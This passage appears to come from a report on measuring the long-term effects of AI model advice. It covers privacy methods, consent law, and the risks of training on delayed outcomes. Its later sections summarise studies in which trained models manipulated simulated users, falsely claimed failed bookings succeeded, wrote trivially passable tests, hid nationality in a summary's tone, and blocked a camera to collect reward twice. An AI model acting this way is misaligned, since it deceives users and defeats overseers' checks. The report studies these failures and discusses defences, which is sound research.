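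Following people over time makes their privacy harder to protect, because each new figure about the same people reveals a little more about them. In the simplest accounting, the ε values add up. If a company measures six outcomes at three times, it publishes 18 figures, and each gets an eighteenth of the total ε. Among 1,000 people, the noise in each figure rises from 1.4 points to about 25. More refined accounting reduces this increase but doesn't eliminate it. So a company that wants differential privacy has another reason to choose one main outcome in advance.

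Protecting privacy is much easier when studying a large snapshot of conversations than when linking conversations to later records. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, used Urania, Google's differentially private counterpart to Clio, to study 2.1 million Gemini conversations. They kept the total ε for all their statistics at 0.04 or below, and nobody looked at any images or prompts.

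Their guarantee, though, covers each conversation rather than each person. If someone had 200 conversations in the sample, the combined limit could be as high as 200 × 0.04, or 8. e^ε would then be nearly 3,000, so the guarantee would provide almost no protection. A study that follows people for months therefore has to protect each person's whole history, for instance by counting each person only once.

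Users also have to trust the company, which sees their true answers before it adds noise. Mitchell and colleagues suggest local differential privacy, in which each user's device adds the noise before sending anything. For a yes-or-no question, the device could send the true answer 52.5% of the time and the opposite otherwise, which gives an ε of 0.1. A single answer would then reveal little about the user, but the estimate for 1,000 people would be uncertain by about 32 percentage points. The company would need around 400,000 people to reduce that to 1.6 points.

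### The people noise hides

Suppose 50 users have recently been in hospital with psychosis, and a new model raises the number who get worse from five to 15. Noise with a standard deviation of 14 people could easily hide that harm, or make a similar increase appear when nothing had changed. A clean room with a minimum group size of 100 would release no figure for these users.

Averages for all users wouldn't reveal a rare harm, because ten extra cases among a million people are too few to detect. The methods that best protect privacy are therefore the least able to detect harm to the people an assistant is most likely to hurt. Researchers can't simply drop the protection, because those people are also easier to recognise in a dataset, where few others resemble them.

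The company could accept a weaker privacy guarantee for this group. At ε = 1, the noise among 50 people falls to 2.8 points, but one person's record could make a result 2.7 times as likely. The company could also combine ten months of data. With 50 new patients each month, the group would reach 500 and the noise would again be about 2.8 points, but the harm would continue while the company waited.

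It is probably better to ask these people to join a clinical study. Researchers bound by medical confidentiality could then look at exact outcomes and call a participant who seemed to be in trouble. Neither is possible with an anonymous total. Some people would refuse, and those most at risk might be the least able to give meaningful consent. But data from 50 willing patients would be far more informative than a noisy figure for 50 people who didn't know they were being counted.

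The minimum size of a published group should also depend on what the figure reveals. In an example from Anthropic's appendix, narrowing a finding down to 20 identifiable people who like swimming does little harm, but narrowing one down to 20 who have asked for advice on ending a relationship could do a lot.

### Consent and the law

For a week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 people. It hid some of their friends' cheerful posts from one group and some of the gloomy ones from another. People who saw fewer cheerful posts used slightly fewer positive words, a drop of about one word in a thousand. Researchers from Facebook and Cornell University published the results in 2014, and many people were outraged. The researchers had treated acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent, and the journal later printed an expression of concern.

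The effect on users was tiny, so the anger was mostly about Facebook not having asked them first. Unfortunately, a company could also conclude that Facebook's mistake was publishing the results, since companies run similar tests all the time without telling anyone.

In Europe, the GDPR sets three relevant limits. A company must collect personal data for a stated purpose and can't freely reuse them for another. It must not keep them in identifiable form for longer than that purpose requires. It also may not process health data unless a specific exception applies, such as explicit consent. A classifier's label such as "signs of depression" may well count as health data, even if the user never mentioned a diagnosis. The law loosens the purpose and storage limits for scientific research, provided that safeguards protect the people involved.

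Anonymous data fall outside these rules, but linked histories rarely qualify. Anthropic assesses anonymity against draft guidance from the European Data Protection Board, which sets three tests. Nobody should be able to single out one person's record, match it to information held elsewhere, or infer something specific about an individual. A file with one row per person, covering a year of their conversations, would probably fail the first test.

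People can also withdraw consent. To delete the woman's record if she changes her mind, the company must be able to find it, which means keeping the identifier that makes the record risky. Mitchell and colleagues recommend dynamic consent, in which researchers ask participants for permission again as a study develops. This is fairer than a single form at the start, particularly since people often reveal more in open conversation than they expected to when they signed. But if 80% of participants agree to each request, only 41% remain after four requests.

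In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's maker, to explain how they measure, test and monitor the harm their companion chatbots may do, especially to children and teenagers. The FTC also asked how the companies use and share personal information from conversations. It did not require any company to start following its users, but a company that had never looked for harm would have had little to report.

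### Surveillance or ignorance

People tell assistants things they would not tell a doctor or a spouse. If a company links those conversations to medical or pay records, an insurer, a divorce lawyer or a government may later try to obtain the linked data, whatever the company promised. Advertisers would want it too. If users come to expect this, those who most need privacy, such as someone planning to leave a violent partner, may stop asking for help.

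But not tracking later outcomes also hurts people, because a company may never find out that a new model has left a small share of its users seriously worse off. Companies already look closely at individuals when they have a reason to. When Anthropic uses Clio to find people who break its rules, it drops the minimum group sizes, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. If a company may identify users in order to ban them, it is hard to argue that it should never follow users, even with their permission, to see whether its advice hurt them.

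Measuring outcomes and protecting privacy conflict less than they seem to, because the most common question takes the least data to answer. A company can learn which of two versions leaves people better off on average by assigning users at random and surveying them anonymously. Linking records becomes worthwhile when the company needs to know who was harmed, or when people can't reliably report the outcome themselves. In those cases, the company should ask users' permission first, keep as little data as possible, and preferably have an outside body hold the linked records.

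| Method | Data needed | Main privacy risk | Information gained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anonymous follow-up questions | Survey answers and the version each group used | Low, unless people identify themselves in their answers | Average effect of a randomised change |
| Opt-in panel | Repeated answers under one code, perhaps with usage summaries | A growing record of each volunteer | How individuals change, among people willing to join |
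| Donated chat exports | Full histories, usually with a survey | Sensitive text, including other people's secrets | What people asked over years, and how they judge the advice now |
| Automated classifiers | Conversations on the company's own servers | Private details in summaries, and no consent to the particular study | Common patterns of use, but no outcomes outside the chat |
| Clean room | Usage and outside records with a shared identifier | Leaks through repeated queries, and matching that people didn't expect | Later outcomes for large groups |
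| Direct joining | One row per person with both usage and outcomes | Exposure of whole lives if the file leaks | Who benefited and who was harmed, including in small groups |

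## Using delayed outcomes to train or select a model

A company can use delayed outcomes in three ways. It can audit a released model to find out whether users ended up better or worse off. It can block a release if people who tried the new model did worse than people who used the old one. Or it can train a model using the outcome as a reward signal.

A measure that works well in an audit can fail as a reward signal, because training changes the model's replies in whatever way raises the measure.

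### Auditing, blocking and rewarding

Suppose users report how satisfied they are three months after asking for advice, and one in 10,000 of a model's possible replies contains a trick that raises this score without helping anyone, for instance by convincing people that their lives used to be worse than they were. An audit of 1,000 conversations has only about a 10% chance of including the trick at least once (1 − 0.9999^1,000), and one case would hardly affect the average.

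Using the measure to block a release puts slightly more pressure on it. If a company has three candidate models and drops the one with the least satisfied users, it may keep a model that uses the trick a little more often, though nothing has pushed any of the three towards using it.

Training pushes the model toward the trick. If the company samples a million replies during training, about 100 will contain it. Those replies get high rewards, so the model uses the trick more often, which earns more high rewards. Eventually most replies may contain it. The satisfaction score was a fair measure of the old model's replies, but nobody has checked it on replies that use the trick.

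### Rating advice after seeing the result

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to train on hindsight ratings without waiting for real outcomes. The method simulates what happens after the advice and shows the rater the result before collecting a rating.

Someone who rates advice as soon as she has read it has to predict what will happen if she follows it. Liang and colleagues call the benefit she predicts the foresight value. In simplified form:

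foresight value = average of U(s), with s drawn from b(s | z)

Here, s is a possible state of the world, such as whether a television has the 8K resolution she needs, and U(s) is how much she would benefit in that state. The term b(s | z) is the probability she assigns to that state, given her state of mind z after the conversation. The assistant's reply affects z, so the assistant can raise the foresight value by making her too optimistic.

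The hindsight value replaces her beliefs with a simulator's:

hindsight value = average of U(s), with s drawn from P(s | w)

The simulator's information, w, does not include the conversation, so nothing the assistant writes can change P. The reply still affects which television she buys, but not how that television turns out.

Suppose a shopper wants a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. An honest assistant tells her so, and she buys nothing, which is worth 0. A dishonest assistant claims that one set is 8K, and she buys it, 90% sure that the claim is true. If an 8K set is worth 1 to her and any other set −1, the lie has a foresight value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, so training on immediate ratings would favour it. Once the simulation reveals that the set isn't 8K, the lie is worth −1, and training favours the honest reply.

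Even an inaccurate simulator removes the incentive to exaggerate, because its mistakes don't depend on what the reply claims.

The simulation also has to cover a long enough period. If each month counts 10% less than the one before, the first month carries only 10% of the total weight. Simulating the first month plus the next 12 still leaves out 25% of the weight, while simulating the first month plus the next 36 leaves out 2%. Liang and colleagues prove that the error shrinks in this way as the simulated period gets longer.

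### The shopping experiments

Liang and colleagues tested the method mainly on shopping. A simulated customer with a fixed requirement asked a chatbot about three products whose features only the chatbot could see, then bought one or left without buying. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and supplied the ratings.

The researchers also calculated each customer's true utility, which was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that didn't meet the requirement. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid.

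When the small model Llama-2-7B was trained on immediate ratings, customers' average satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but true utility fell to −0.71. With hindsight ratings, satisfaction was 0.41 and true utility 0.18. True utility was still positive (0.12) when Llama-2-7B itself was the simulator, so the method didn't depend on having a much stronger model.

The researchers then recruited 200 people for a study with ten shopping scenarios. They randomly assigned each person to consult a version of Llama-3-8B trained on either immediate ratings or hindsight ratings. Participants decided what to buy and rated the chatbot. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

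| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that relied on immediate ratings could not have told which model was better. Those ratings differed by 0.05 points, which is well within what chance would produce with 100 people per group. After people learned the outcome, the ratings differed by 1.06 points, or about 0.8 standard deviations.

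Although the study had 200 participants, its evidence is limited because the researchers generated the chatbots' answers in advance. It compared ten sets of answers from each model rather than 100 separate conversations. The hindsight-trained model did better consistently across the scenarios, which is reassuring. But both models were small, and participants spent about five minutes on a purchase that cost them nothing.

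The task also had a known right answer. A simulator can look up a television's resolution in a product table, but no table lists how the woman with the job offer will feel in six months. The simulator would have to guess, and its errors would depend on whether the assistant recommended accepting the job, not on how it described the job. If the simulator overestimated how happy people would be at small companies, training would teach the assistant to recommend jobs there.

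Ratings given in hindsight can also miss alternatives the user never learned about. In one of the researchers' examples, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the hindsight-trained chatbot mentioned only the more expensive one. The customer bought it, for a true utility of 770/950, or 0.81. She never learned about the cheaper one, so she had no reason to give the chatbot a lower rating. Real users face the same problem, since someone who takes a new job never finds out how staying would have gone.

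### Training on what really happened

Real outcomes would avoid the simulator's errors, but they arrive late. If a company doesn't wait for them, many of its labels will be wrong. Suppose 40 of 100 users will eventually accept a job offer, but only ten have done so after a week. A company that trained on the first week's data would wrongly count the other 30 as refusals. *DMRL* (2026) lists many corrections for this problem from advertising, where people often buy long after they click. Most of them are designed for yes-or-no events such as purchases, not for measures such as life satisfaction.

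*GenRec* (2026) describes how Netflix trains a recommendation model without waiting for long-term outcomes. Netflix considers the true long-term measures "noisy and delayed", so it uses past data to estimate which kinds of viewing go with long-term satisfaction, and gives those examples more weight. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a similar method at Pinterest for increasing return visits. Both methods depend on surrogates, with the weaknesses described earlier. An assistant also has more ways to exploit a weak surrogate than a recommendation model does, because it can write anything rather than only choose from a catalogue.

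Noise is a second problem. Suppose one kind of reply raises the share of people who are happy with their decision six months later from 50% to 52%. A company would need about 9,800 outcomes for each kind of reply to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the same kind of reply raised the share of thumbs-up ratings from 50% to 60%, about 390 ratings for each kind would be enough.

The third problem is credit assignment, or working out which of many answers caused a result. Suppose each user has 200 conversations in the three months before a survey, and together these explain a tenth of the variation in well-being between users. If each conversation matters equally and independently, it explains a two-thousandth of the variation, which is a correlation of only about 0.02. The company would need data from nearly 16,000 users to detect that. If it instead gave all 200 conversations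 the same reward, one about a recipe would get as much credit as one about a career decision.

Randomly assigning users to two versions of a model avoids this problem, but it produces only one number for the whole model. That is enough to block a release, but far too little information to train a model on which sentences to write. Nie and colleagues consider it an open question how to use even quick signals, such as emoji reactions and replies within ten minutes, effectively in reinforcement learning.

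### Rewarding a model for changing its users

Even with perfect data on outcomes, a company could train the wrong behaviour. If it rewards an assistant for the woman's job satisfaction six months later, the assistant can earn the reward by helping her choose a better job or by gradually persuading her that nobody enjoys work and she should stop expecting to. In the second case, training would teach the assistant to produce the response shift that makes surveys hard to interpret.

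*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this incentive. In one example, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health raises satisfaction more than nagging does. She ends up eating badly and feeling content, which might have horrified her at the start.

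In a second example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, so the first one an AI system shows him scores −100. But it turns him into a believer, and each later one scores +100. If leaving Bob alone scores zero, showing him conspiracy theories has a higher total score from the third step (−100 + 100 + 100 = 100). If only Bob's final opinion counts, the total is higher from the first step, because the converted Bob approves of that one too. Carroll and colleagues call this "carte blanche for influence incentives".

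A hindsight rating is a final opinion of this kind. Liang and colleagues' experiments avoid the problem because their simulated customers want the same thing throughout. Real people don't, and Carroll and colleagues find no satisfactory rule for whose judgement should count. They compare eight, and five of them would apply to the job offer like this:

| Whose judgement counts | Why it is appealing | How it can go wrong |
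| --- | --- | --- |
| Hers before the advice | She gave it before the assistant could influence her | It ties her to goals she may have good reason to drop |
| Hers at each moment | She is the one living through it | The assistant gains by making her easier to please |
| Hers at the end | She knows how things turned out | Her earlier objections no longer count |
| The one she would have formed without the assistant | It lets her views develop naturally | It ignores any better views the assistant could help her reach |
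| Every one she might come to hold | No version of her ends up worse off | The only acceptable action may be to do nothing |

Measuring over a longer period can expose clickbait, which people enjoy at first and resent later, but it also gives slow manipulation more time to take effect.

### What models learned from simulated users

These examples show that the incentive exists, but not that training would lead a model to act on it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether it would by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Within a few rounds, the model encouraged drug use and theft when users wanted approval for them, and claimed to have booked tickets when the booking had failed.

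One of their settings was a small version of training on outcomes. Users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, then acted, and the experience affected their later feedback. The researchers made the harmful choice feel good at first, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. The model learned to leave out the risks so that more people would make that choice.

In another test, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and gave harmful encouragement only to them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. An average over all users would hardly have changed, and standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't detect the problem.

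About five months after this study appeared, OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update, whose training rewards included real users' clicks. Later research suggests that the problem varies with the setting. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models in three settings adapted from Williams and colleagues' work. Larger models exploited vulnerable users less when the assistant played a therapist (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation) but more when it played a general adviser (0.81), so a company can't assume that a bigger model will be safer. Most existing safety tests didn't predict which models would become harmful.

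Eshuijs and colleagues also found that earlier safety training still gave models some protection when they learned only from replies they had just written. Training on other replies bypassed that protection. This is worrying for delayed outcomes, because by the time an outcome is known, the reply is months old and usually came from an earlier model.

Neither study used real users, and both teams designed some of the simulated users to reward harmful replies. The experiments therefore show that training can produce a model that exploits such people, if they exist, but they don't measure how common such people are.

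### Rewarding foresight instead of results

One response is to stop rewarding a model for results altogether. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, propose rewarding each step according to how useful an overseer expects it to be. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for everything that follows it:

ordinary reward for step 1 = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

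Here r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards at each step, and γ is a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count less. MONA, which stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, replaces all the later terms:

MONA reward for step 1 = r₁ + the overseer's approval of step 1

Suppose an assistant lowers the woman's expectations in the first week, and she reports being satisfied in the twelfth. Ordinary reinforcement learning over the whole period would reward the first week's reply for the later report. With MONA, the reward for that reply depends only on the overseer's judgment of it in the first week. An overseer who finds the reply discouraging will give it a low score, even without suspecting a plan to influence the survey.

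Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three artificial settings. In the first, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that almost any program would pass, and its programs did badly on tests it had not written. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but wrote better programs.

In the second setting, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then used only the summary to decide whether to approve the loan. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right answer. After ordinary training, the model encoded nationality in the summary's tone by describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one, but it did not do this after MONA training.

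In the third setting, a simple grid world, an ordinary agent blocked a camera so it could collect a reward twice, and a MONA agent did not. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced this difference.

The protection disappeared when approval depended on results. In a variant of the loan test, the researchers had a frozen model finish the task from each summary and used its score as the approval. The model being trained went back to hiding nationality in its summaries. Farquhar and colleagues regard this as a warning about hindsight feedback, including Liang and colleagues' method. They consider approval safest when it comes from an overseer's prediction, less safe when it relies on simulated outcomes, and least safe when it relies on real ones.

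However, the two methods address different problems. MONA can't stop a model from flattering someone within a single reply, which is close to the problem that hindsight ratings address. Farquhar and colleagues also don't recommend MONA for today's systems, because they think developers can still detect and fix most reward hacking, and MONA may prevent a model from learning good strategies that people don't understand.

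MONA also depends on the overseer's foresight, which is often poor for personal decisions. In Levitt's experiment, people who were unsure about an important change were happier six months later if the coin toss led them to make it. A cautious overseer might have approved of advice against the change, and nobody would discover the mistake without evidence from real outcomes.

### The case for long-term measures in training

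Mitchell and colleagues want training to include long-term measures. They object that current methods use only people's immediate preferences, and don't penalise a model if those preferences deteriorate over months of use. They propose turning the long-term measures into "enforceable constraints or scalar feedback". For example, a system could check users' messages for signs of declining skills and use those signs as part of the reward.

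Their argument has force because leaving long-term effects out of training gives immediate ratings more influence, and in Liang and colleagues' experiment those ratings drove true utility down to −0.71. *Beyond Reactive Safety* (2025) offers some evidence that training can take long-term effects into account. In it, a language model projects events that might follow its advice, such as a change in employment after an economic policy, and these projections serve as training feedback. The method improved the model's advice, but it is a proof of concept based on simulated events.

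The proposal to use such measures as scalar feedback is harder to defend. Suppose a company rewards an assistant when users' messages contain fewer signs of loneliness. The assistant could earn the reward by changing the subject whenever someone seems about to mention loneliness, without making anyone less lonely. Such measures already miss people who don't voice what they feel. An audit can allow for this by giving a sample of users a questionnaire, but training on the measures would make the problem worse.

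A questionnaire sent outside the chat would be harder to manipulate, though the assistant could still influence the person who fills it in. Constraints are the better part of the proposal, because a model that already meets a limit is not rewarded for pushing the measure further.

### Safer arrangements

A company can use outcomes without rewarding them directly by helping raters predict them better. Suppose it randomly gives people with job offers either encouraging or questioning replies. Raters expect 80% of the first group and 60% of the second to be glad of their decision after six months, but the real figures are 62% and 66%. The company can show raters these results and add a line to their guidelines, such as "check whether the reply asks about the employer's finances." The raters then judge new replies without knowing the outcomes, as an overseer does in MONA, but they predict those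 outcomes better than before.

This also lets people examine a lesson before the model learns it. If the data showed that users were happier after an assistant told them to expect less from life, the people writing the guidelines could leave that out. With a reward signal, the model would learn it automatically. Goodhart's law can still apply to guidelines, since a model might learn to ask about finances in every reply and ignore the answer, so the company should repeat the comparison after training.

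A second safeguard is to hold out at least one outcome from the rewards, the guidelines and the simulator. A company that trains on users' reported satisfaction could hold out their payslips, or their partners' opinions of how they are doing. Liang and colleagues could tell that training on immediate ratings had gone wrong because they also calculated true utility, which fell as satisfaction rose.

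A held-out outcome loses its value if the company keeps using it to choose between models, because of the winner's curse. The final check should therefore use results from people whose data was not used to choose the model.

A third option is a veto, which uses an outcome to reject a model but never to reward one. For example, a company could choose the more helpful of two versions, then refuse to release it if the share of users whose well-being reliably deteriorates exceeds a limit. Making contented users report even more contentment would not help a model pass.

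A veto is safer when applied after training than during it. Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This reduced harm in some settings, but in the booking test the model unexpectedly switched from lying about failed bookings to talking users out of travelling, which the filter often missed. The model was still rewarded for high user ratings, and the filter had blocked only one way of getting them.

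A veto at release can also fail if the company keeps submitting new models. If each harmful model has a 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten passes is 65% (1 − 0.9^10). When a model fails, the company should find out why before it trains another.
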